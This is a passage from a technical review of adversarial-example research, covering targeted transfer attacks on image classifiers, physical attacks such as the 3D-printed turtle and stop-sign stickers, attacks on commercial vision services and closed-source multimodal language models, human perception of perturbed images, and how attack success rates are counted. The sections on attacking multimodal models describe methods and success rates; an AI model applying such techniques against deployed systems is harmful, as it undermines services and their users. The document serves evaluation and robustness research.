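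Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 300 steps on 1,000 pictures from a 2017 attack competition, using the target that the organisers had assigned to each picture and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. At each step, all their attacks randomly resized and padded the picture, smoothed the gradient and added momentum from earlier steps. The random resizing helped most, because it keeps the attack from relying on quirks of the surrogate. Smoothing or momentum alone made little difference.

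They also tried a simpler loss, the negative of the target class's logit. Each pair of numbers gives the share of pictures classified as the target class after 20 steps and after 300.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9% / 42.6% | 29.3% / 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3% / 30.4% | 24.0% / 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception v3 | 2.4% / 4.1% | 3.0% / 9.4% |
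| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1% / 19.4% | 17.2% / 43.7% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7% / 0.6% | 3.3% / 11.2% |
| Inception v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6% / 2.4% | 0.8% / 2.9% |

After 20 steps, results with the two losses look similar for most pairs of networks. After 300 steps, the logit loss does much better wherever attacks transfer at all. The choice of networks matters at least as much as the choice of loss, since no attack did well from or to Inception v3.

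The success of the logit loss is surprising because it ignores every class except the target. In the two-input classifier, it drives the attack to (0.9, 0.9), where C's logit is 2.7 but B's is 4.5, so the attack fails on its own surrogate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss's advantage over cross-entropy to the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. At p = 0.99 this slope is only −0.01, while the slope of the logit loss is still −1.

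This explanation seems incomplete. The attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the momentum step divides every gradient by its own size, so a smaller gradient should matter little until it rounds to zero. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Cross-entropy puts as much total weight on lowering the rival logits as on raising the target's, and the strongest rivals on the surrogate may not be the strongest on the victim. That would also fit their finding that the margin loss, which also depends on a rival, transferred consistently worse than the logit loss.

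Stopping an attack early can reverse the comparison between losses. In a test with several surrogates similar to the victim, a third loss called Po+Trip succeeded more often than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%), but less often after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%). The choice of target class can also reverse the comparison. Cross-entropy reached the class ranked second for the clean picture in 89.9% of cases, and the logit loss in 83.8%. For the class ranked last, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%.

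Zhao and colleagues also removed the limit on how much the attack could change an image, and the resulting images began to show recognisable parts of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that different networks share and people can see, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with features that mean nothing to people.

### Targeted transfer between classifiers in recent tests

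Later methods have raised the lowest of these rates the most. For example, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a round of fine-tuning to a finished adversarial image and averages the versions produced along the way. For cross-entropy attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the targeted success rate from 11.3% to 50.3%. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the rate rose from 3.9% to 13.6%, which is still low.

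*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on three more recent networks: ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional, and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50 and the budget was 16/255. The 500 pictures came from the same competition, and every network had labelled them correctly before the attacks. The table shows five of the seven attacks.

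| Attack | Any wrong label, average of victims | Target on the surrogate | Target on ConvNeXt-B | Target on ViT-B | Target on Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 100% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 27.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 61.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PGD | 6.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best attack, OPS, produced the target class on 11.7% of pictures on average, about a sixth of its untargeted success rate. With a budget of 4/255, its average targeted success rate fell to 0.3%.

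Wang and colleagues say that the low targeted success rates mainly reflect poor transfer, not failed optimisation. This is right for PGD and OPS, which nearly always reached the target on the surrogate, but not for BFA and AWT, which mostly failed there too. All seven attacks ran for only ten steps, half the number that Zhao and colleagues had already found too few. So we can't tell how much of the gap between 72.5% on DenseNet-121 in 2020 and 20.2% on ConvNeXt-B in 2026 comes from the newer victim model.

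Their untargeted results also show why it is useful to count separately how often an attack produces its target label. PGD misled the ordinary networks on 6.2% of pictures when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 78.5% when it was an adversarially trained Swin-B. Wang and colleagues warn that a high untargeted rate at this budget may come from general damage to the picture. Such damage is unlikely to produce one chosen label out of a thousand. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* covers both targeted and untargeted attacks, yet its glossary defines the attack success rate as the misclassification rate.

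Similar architecture does not ensure transfer either. At a budget of 4/255, each attack computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 misled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on at most 2.2% of pictures. In the other direction, each attack succeeded on at most 6.4%.

### Printed photographs, a turtle and road signs

Photographing an attacked object can change its apparent viewpoint, lighting, focus and colours, and any of these changes can undo a small perturbation. In the best-known physical tests, the attackers had full access to the classifier, so the uncertainty came from the photography rather than from an unknown network.

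In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarially altered ImageNet pictures, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs with Inception v3. With the fast gradient sign method and a budget of 16/255, about two-thirds of the photographs got a wrong label, compared with about a fifth when the printed pictures were unaltered. The finer changes made by iterative attacks, including one aimed at the least likely class, survived printing less well. The main figures measure how often the correct label was lost, not how often a photograph was classified as the attack's target class.

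In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues counted how often the classifier chose the attacker's target class. Their attack optimises the average result over many simulated viewpoints, distances and lighting conditions, instead of the result for one image. They 3D-printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and photographed each 100 times.

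| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

By the untargeted test, the attack succeeded on 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs. Nearly a third of the baseball photographs were given a wrong label other than the attacker's target. The classifier labelled an ordinary printed turtle correctly almost every time, so the altered surface of the adversarial turtle caused the errors. But a hundred photographs of one turtle are not independent trials. They show how stable the attack is across viewpoints, and results from two objects are weak evidence of how often it would work on another.

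Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier output "Speed Limit 45" (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2018). The classifier gave the target label to every photograph taken from fixed positions and to 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But it distinguished only 17 kinds of sign and received images already cropped to the sign.

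Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (2017) that a car has to find a sign as well as label it. They ran two common object detectors, which do both, on images of the altered signs, and the detectors still found stop signs. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues responded with posters and stickers designed to fool the detector YOLOv2. It missed the stop sign in more than 85% of indoor video frames. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers.

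This counters the claim that detectors are safe, but it doesn't restore the targeted result, because the detector overlooks the sign rather than classifying it as a speed limit sign. Definitions can also obscure this difference. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) defines the targeted success rate as reaching the desired class while leaving other models unaffected, so a turtle classified as a rifle by two models would apparently score worse than one that fooled only the first.

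### Services that return labels

An attacker on a commercial service usually knows neither its network nor its list of possible labels. Liu and colleagues sent their adversarial images to Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2% got labels close to the target. For images computed on four surrogate networks, the figures were 76% and 18%.

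Liu and colleagues judged by eye how close Clarifai's labels were to the target, which was hard to avoid because Clarifai did not have ImageNet's labels. For an unaltered photograph of a rose hip, its top labels were "fruit", "fall", "food", "little" and "wildlife". When they attacked a picture of a dog sled with "rose hip" as the target, Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season". The attack failed if judged by the ImageNet label, but these labels fit a rose hip about as well as the ones Clarifai gave the real rose hip.

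Zhao and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision with 100 pictures and four different surrogates. The service returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if the true class was missing from the list, and a targeted one if the target appeared on it, treating classes of similar meaning as the same. The untargeted success rate was 51% with either the logit loss or cross-entropy. The targeted rate was 18% with the logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy.

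Under these rules, a list that contains both the correct label "dog" and the target "teapot" counts as a targeted success but an untargeted failure. Subtracting the targeted success rate from the untargeted rate therefore does not give the share of unintended misclassifications, although it would for a classifier with a single output.

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), attacks computed with CLIP changed the results of image search services run by Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. The results matched the target concept exactly in more than 40% of cases on each service. The rise from 18% does not measure how much attacks have improved, because searching for images and returning a list of labels are different tasks.

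### Judging a description

Multimodal language models answer in sentences, so there is no target class to check. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced M-Attack, formally requires the model's output to equal a chosen target description. Practical tests don't apply that rule, because a model can describe the same scene in many ways. M-Attack uses a target image that fits the description and changes the source image until surrogate models represent the two images similarly. The experimenter then has to decide whether the victim model's answer is close enough to the target description.

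One method is to count keywords. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) uses three human-assigned keywords for each target image and reports how often the answer contains at least one, at least two or all three. This is easy to check but crude. If the keywords are "dog", "frisbee" and "grass", the answer "a man asleep on the grass" passes at the lowest level, while "a puppy leaps for a flying disc on a lawn" fails at every level.

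The other common method asks a language model to rate how similar two descriptions are. The choice of method can change the measured success rate considerably. The same 2025 paper reports a success rate of 37.0% for its attack on Claude 3.5 when one matching keyword counts as success, but 12% to 17%, depending on the attack's settings, when success is judged by similarity score.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses keywords to check a GPT-based judge. On all six models it tested, every attack's success rate fell as more keywords were required. The ranking of the attacks could also change. On GPT-5.4, the paper's own attack ranked first when one keyword or all keywords had to appear, but not at the intermediate level.

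Even with a fixed judge, attacks still mislead a model more often than they make it produce the target. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), the new attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 67% of pictures but produced the target on only 26%. For M-Attack, the figures were 52% and 7%.

### What the 2026 rates rest on

The largest recent test comes from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It proceeds as follows:

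1. Pair each of 1,000 source pictures with a random photograph as its target.
2. Change the source by at most 16/255 per value, over 300 steps, so that five surrogates represent it like the target. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, the image model DINOv2 and a small multimodal model.
3. Ask the victim to describe both the altered picture and the target photograph in no more than 25 words.
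4. Have GPT-4o score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and count 0.5 or more as a success.

The attack aligns whole images and matches groups of small patches. It varies brightness and colour during the search so that the result depends less on any one surrogate. The table gives its success rate and average similarity score on three pairs of models, with the success rate of an earlier attack, MPCAttack, for comparison.

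| Victim | Success rate | Average similarity | MPCAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 0.56 | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 0.51 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 0.64 | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 0.59 | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 0.62 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 0.65 | 71.3% |

The weakest attack in the comparison scored 0.1% on average across six commercial models, so unrelated pairs of descriptions almost never pass. A lenient judge therefore doesn't explain these rates. But this test is easier to pass than one that requires a particular class label. GPT-4o checks whether the two descriptions share a main subject, and a description that mentions both the original object and the target might still pass.

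The success rate also depends on the similarity threshold. Across the five newest models that Jia and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 66.7% and the average similarity was 0.542. Given these averages, at most 52% of the pairs could have reached a stricter threshold of 0.9. That upper limit assumes that every failure scored zero and every success below 0.9 scored exactly 0.5, so the true share could be much lower.

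The choice of pictures also had a large effect on the success rate. On six commercial models, the attack averaged 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs but 85.5% on the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used for their detailed comparisons. The main reason is that the smaller set was easier, since two earlier attacks also did about 10 points better on it. Jia and colleagues also chose their attack's settings on 100 pairs, which could have inflated the second figure.

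Outsiders do not know how a service resizes, compresses or filters a picture before its model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested some possibilities by processing the attacked pictures before submitting them. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. An attack on a service may therefore fail because of a filter rather than because the model is more robust.

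An attacker may not need to know exactly which cleaning program protects a classifier. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted attacks through one cleaning program and tested them on eight others placed in front of the same classifier. With a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded in 80.4% of cases on average. The attacker knew the classifier in these tests, but would not know the model behind a commercial service.

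Results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. On the same 1,000 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack did worse on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, and worse on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but better on the newer Gemini than on the older one. The subtitle of the 2025 M-Attack paper gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but in Jia and colleagues' tests M-Attack reached only 21.9% on GPT-5.4. Its success rate on Claude rose, from 7% on Claude 3.5 in *SGHA-Attack* to 53.5% on Opus 4.8. These tests used different pictures, judges and surrogates, so it is unknown how much of either change is due to the newer models.

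## What people see in adversarial images

Researchers who report a success rate for an adversarial attack assume that people still see the original object in the changed picture. If the attack has drawn in another object, a classifier that names that object is not mistaken. Most experimenters limit the size of the change and take for granted that a change with a small norm leaves the original object as it was.

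### Why a small norm is not enough

A perturbation with a small norm can change the class people see, while one with a larger norm can leave it unchanged. In slides for *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow shows MNIST digits from different classes that lie close together, including a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing each of the 7's 784 pixels by 0.12, so that the black background turns dark grey and the white strokes dull slightly, produces an L2 change of 3.36. The greyed 7 is therefore farther from the original than the 9 is, although anyone would still read it as a 7.

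Small changes can also alter what people see in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that hiding a small object takes only a small L2 change. They cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who found that L-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite an example in which a change of 16/255, the usual limit in transfer tests, made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Both are ImageNet classes, so "shower curtain" would be a defensible label. A random change of the same size would look meaningless to people.

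A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed pictures of the same object closer together than pictures of different objects, we could correctly label any new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified, to test how often small changes alter what people see. A change counted if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label. An automated method changed the label for 55% of the digits, altering about 26 pixels per digit when it succeeded. With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of the digits and a researcher working by hand on 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

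Classifiers trained to ignore large changes also tended to ignore changes that altered the digit people saw. On digits that people had relabelled after the 26-pixel changes, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five defended ones. The MNIST network with a proof of robustness at 0.4 gave the original label for 96% of the automated examples at that budget, which looks excellent by the usual measure, but it matched the labels people gave for only 63% of them.

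### When people label the images that beat a robust classifier

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines what people see in the images that defeat a strong defence. The team's best CIFAR-10 network labelled 73.71% of the test pictures correctly after AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong.

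The three human raters classified about 64% of the pictures correctly on average, and the fourth rater, GPT-4, classified 44% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently produced an image of a different object. The remaining invalid pictures showed nothing clear.

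To reach 100% robust accuracy on this test, a classifier would therefore have to give some pictures a label that people reject. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set. They predict that robust accuracy would stop improving near that level, even with unlimited computing power.

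That match is less impressive than it looks, because the human figure depends on the untested assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures the network got right. The 727 may also include pictures that were unclear before the attack, since the network mislabelled about 630 test pictures without any attack and the validity rule depends only on the attacked version.

The real ceiling could be lower, because AutoAttack was searching for the network's mistakes and changed what people saw only as a side effect. An attack on a classifier that labeled images exactly as people do would search for perturbations that change how people label the image, and it might find many more of them within the same budget. So the study gives good grounds for doubting 100% as a goal at 8/255, but it doesn't establish what the goal should be.

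### A slight bias and a changed judgement

People give most adversarial images the same label as the originals. Several experiments have tested whether the perturbation affects people at all, and it seems to have a weak effect.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The attack used ten networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blur in human peripheral vision. It changed pixel values by up to 32/255. People can notice changes of that size on a screen, but they generally still recognise the object when they have time to look.

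The control was the same perturbation added upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. This was true of 22 of 35 viewers on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe what appears to be the same experiment, with matching numbers of viewers, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

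People might make extra mistakes only because the perturbation covers something important, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". With changes of 40/255, people picked the attack's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The perturbation must have carried some information about the target, though people could not choose the correct answer.

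Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 levels out of 255. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class:

- One version had been altered to look more like its own class to a network, and the other less.
- One had been altered towards a wrong class, and the other carried the mirror image of the same perturbation.
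- The two had been altered towards different wrong classes, and people had to answer for each class in turn. They might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

The last design is the most convincing, because a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain why people's answers shift with the question. In that experiment, people followed the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance across all four sizes of change. At the smallest size they followed it 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to create the attack followed it 85.3% of the time.

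We would see a rate of 52% if the perturbation decided 4 of every 100 choices and people guessed the other 96. With hundreds of participants, an effect that small is statistically reliable, but it doesn't require any of them to believe that the omelette was a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single pictures and asked for the class, people made few errors even at 16 levels, so by the standard for targeted attacks on classifiers, these attacks on people almost always failed.

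### Guessing what the machine saw

People can do better when asked which label a machine gave an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. People chose AlexNet's label over a random one from the same set 74% of the time. In another experiment, 89% of people did better than chance at guessing which wrong label a network had given an altered digit.

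Zhou and Firestone mostly report the share of people who beat chance, which shows how widespread an effect is but little about its size. With all 48 labels on the screen, guessing gives one match on average, so a person with two or three matches beats chance. The 88% who beat chance in that version may still have chosen different labels from AlexNet's for most of the patterns.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a reply from 2020, argues that people's agreement with the classifier came largely from educated guesses based on features such as colour. For example, an orange-yellow blob fits "bagel" better than most random alternatives. When the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection by offering people AlexNet's first and second choices together, such as "bagel" and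 "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the patterns. The disagreement is about how closely a pattern must resemble an object before someone can be said to see the object in it. Guessing a machine's answer is also a different task from naming what a picture shows.

### Attacks without a norm limit

Some attacks recolour a photograph or rebuild it with an image generator. They can change every pixel a lot, so no norm gives even a rough assurance that the picture looks natural or still shows the same thing, and only people can judge whether it does.

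*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test, with 346 raters and six untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each rater scored 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The first three attacks in the table change colours, and the others use diffusion models.

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Altered pictures, average rating | Real pictures, average rating |
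|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.2 between raters' naturalness scores for real and altered pictures. The smallest gap was 1.1, so every attack failed this test. The attack that fooled the classifier most often also looked the least natural, and the one that looked most natural rarely fooled it. Automated measures of image quality did not match the raters' judgments well enough to replace them, since their combined score ranked Natural Color Fool first. GPT-4o did better on most attacks but flagged only 29% of AdvPP's pictures as altered.

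These ratings cover only visible editing. Fazlija and colleagues define a successful example as one that people would still give its original label, but they did not ask their raters to name the object. This matters most for ACA, which they say produces new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. The classifier's new label may be reasonable for some of those images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked people which object they saw. They searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that would make one robust ImageNet classifier favour, say, "lion" and another favour "race car". They made 1,008 of these pictures using pairs of classifiers from a set of four, and 60 people chose between the two labels. The other raters' majority choice predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each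 of the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

The two classifiers in a pair always disagree, so every human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average agreement with people over all four classifiers has to be about 50%. Their figures therefore show only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

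Each picture pushed two classifiers towards the labels chosen for them, and people usually agreed that one of those labels was right. A count of attack successes may therefore include cases where people agree with the classifier's label.

### What a sound rating procedure needs

Human ratings can mislead as easily as norms if the procedure is careless. The studies above suggest several requirements:

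- Ask what the picture shows separately from whether someone has edited it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten class labels, because otherwise a person who sees nothing will still guess the right class one time in ten.
- Mix in unaltered pictures at random. Real photographs averaged only 0.6 to 1.0 on the SCOOTER scale, so a rating for altered pictures means little without that baseline.
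- Test whether the perturbation's content matters by including a flipped copy of it, as Elsayed and colleagues did, and report how long people could look.
- Avoid teaching raters what to look for, unless the aim is to measure detection by people who have been warned. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) began with an example of a heavily perturbed picture and then showed several versions of the same photographs.
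- Recruit enough people from outside the field. In *IAP* (2025), which tests a nearly invisible adversarial patch, the raters picked out the altered picture only 4.2% of the time, but there were just 28 of them and all had a background in machine learning.
- Check the raters. Of 128 people invited to the first SCOOTER experiment, 17 failed a colour-vision test although all had reported normal colour vision, and only 74 passed every check.
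- Decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and test whether the real difference is smaller. A study that merely finds no significant difference may have had too few raters to detect one.

Fazlija and colleagues' simulations suggest that 50 raters per attack are enough for stable averages. The researchers estimate the cost at about £215, including payment for people who fail the checks.

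## How to define, count and report attack success

An experimenter can run one targeted attack on one set of pictures and correctly report its success rate as 60%, 63%, 85% or 88%, depending on which labels count as a success and which pictures are included. Papers from 2025 and 2026 make these choices differently.

### Four rates from one attack

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. An experimenter gives each picture a target class that is neither its true class nor the label it already has, and then attacks all 1,000. The results are:

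| Label before the attack | Ends in the target class | Ends in another wrong class | Ends in the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (800) | 480 | 200 | 120 |
| Wrong (200) | 150 | 50 | 0 |

As before, f(x') is the attacked picture's label, c(x) the original's true label and t the target. Of the N test pictures, K start correct. Three rates count only pictures from that group:

- untargeted success = (number with f(x') ≠ c(x)) / K = 680/800 = 85%
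- targeted success = (number with f(x') = t) / K = 480/800 = 60%
- robust accuracy = (number with f(x') = c(x)) / N = 120/1,000 = 12%

If we include the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and divide by all 1,000, targeted success becomes 63% (630/1,000) and untargeted success becomes 88% (880/1,000).

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attack a system that recognises radio transmitters. They calculate success rates for both untargeted and targeted attacks by dividing by all test signals. With their untargeted formula, an attack that does nothing still scores the classifier's ordinary error rate, which is 20% in the example. Their targeted formula includes signals that really come from the target device. They used ten transmitters, so if each sent a tenth of the test signals,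 an accurate classifier would produce a "success rate" of about 10% with no attack. This hardly affects their best result of 98.9%, but it would make a weak attack look more successful than it is.

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) alters the sound of videos to mislead models that answer questions about them, and counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) also starts from correctly classified inputs, in this case radar images, but averages the success rates of the separate classes, which gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. If an attack succeeds on 50% of the 900 images in one class and 90% of the 100 in another, the overall success rate is 54% and the class average is 70%.

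A single study can use different denominators for untargeted and targeted attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide untargeted successes by the number of pictures the classifier labels correctly. For targeted attacks, they exclude pictures that belong to the target class or that the classifier already assigns to it, but keep pictures with some other wrong label. In the example, their formulas give 85% and 63%, and part of the difference comes from counting different sets of pictures. This effect is small for an accurate classifier.

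Filus and Cruz-Duarte count any change of prediction as a success and divide by the total number of pictures. In the example, this gives 83% if the 50 pictures in the bottom row's second column kept their old wrong label, and 88% if they all changed to a new one. The measure also counts a picture whose label changes from wrong to right.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calculates attack success by dividing "successful adversarial examples" by all adversarial examples. If an adversarial example is defined as a misclassified picture, this always gives 100% for untargeted attacks, so the denominator presumably means all attacked pictures. The survey also doesn't specify how to count pictures that the classifier already misclassified before the attack.

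### From untargeted success to robust accuracy

If an attack changes n of the K correct labels to wrong ones, K − n pictures are still correct. Robust accuracy is therefore

(K − n)/N = (K/N) × (1 − n/K)

or clean accuracy × (1 − untargeted success on correct inputs). In the example this is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12.

Putting targeted success into the formula gives 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%, which is too high because it counts the 200 pictures in other wrong classes as correct. Even the 12% is only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy within the budget, because the attack used one target per picture and an untargeted attack might have changed more labels.

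The formula also requires that a picture misclassified before the attack never counts as correct afterwards. An attack can accidentally push such a picture into its true class. If this had happened to 30 of the 50 pictures that ended in another wrong class, the classifier would be right on 150 attacked pictures. Someone who knew only the accuracy before and after the attack would then estimate untargeted success as 1 − 0.15/0.80, or 81%, when the true figure is 85%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses this kind of estimate for attacks where only the altered pictures are available, taking the clean accuracy from a similar set of pictures. A check on 36 models and 19 attacks found the estimate too low, for the same reason.

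An attack success rate computed only on correctly labelled inputs can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order, because each classifier is scored on its own set of inputs. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out that these sets can differ even when the models share the same test pictures. Suppose classifier P labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack changes 450 of those labels, while classifier Q labels 500 correctly and the attack changes 200. Q has the lower attack success rate, 40% compared with 50% for P, but P still labels 450 pictures correctly under attack and Q only 300.

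One remedy is to attack only pictures that every classifier labels correctly, as Ozbulak and colleagues did with seven ImageNet networks. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to the easier pictures, and adding a poor classifier shrinks the set for the others.

A semantic measure changes which labels count as wrong. If 140 of the 200 pictures in other wrong classes received a near-synonym of their true label, and no target is a near-synonym, untargeted success falls from 85% to (480 + 60)/800, or 67.5%, while targeted success stays at 60%. Experimenters who use this measure should also apply it to the unaltered pictures, since some of the 200 pictures misclassified before the attack may have received near-synonyms too.

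### Combining targets

The example has one target for each picture, but a classifier with m classes allows m − 1. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, an attack reaches eight of the nine wrong classes for every picture, and the class it misses varies evenly from picture to picture. Its success rate is then:

- 89% averaged over all targets
- 100% for each picture's easiest target
- 0% for each picture's hardest target
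- 89% for the hardest single class across all pictures

The last two figures are both called "worst case". Carlini and Wagner report the hardest target for each picture, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the hardest single class, which is a milder test.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between pictures. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that tamper with a classifier's training data so that it later gives one particular picture a chosen wrong label. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes with each of the nine possible targets and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.7% of the 900 picture-target pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.4% of them.

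Pictures that the network had labelled correctly throughout ordinary training were harder to attack. For some target classes, the average success rate on these pictures was as low as 47.3%, compared with 93.8% on pictures that were hard to classify. These figures apply only to attacks that tamper with training data. When the attacker changes the picture itself, an average over random targets can hide similar variation.

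### One budget or a whole curve

A success rate at one perturbation budget is a single point on the curve of success rate against budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that the rate depends heavily on the budget, and that some papers report success at a fixed budget while others report the median perturbation size. These two measures can rank attacks differently.

Two attacks might be tested on five correctly labelled pictures. To make the classifier mislabel them, attack 1 needs a change of 0.02 on three pictures and 0.10 on the other two, while attack 2 needs 0.04 on all five. A robustness curve plots the share of pictures still labelled correctly against the budget, which is the largest change allowed. A smaller area under the curve means a stronger attack.

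| Measure | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a budget of 0.03 | 60% | 0% | 1 |
| Success at a budget of 0.05 | 60% | 100% | 2 |
| Median change | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Area under the curve up to 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Area under the curve up to 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 2 |

The area equals the average change needed, counting any change above the top budget as the top budget. The choice of top budget therefore affects the ranking, and a single area can't replace the curve.

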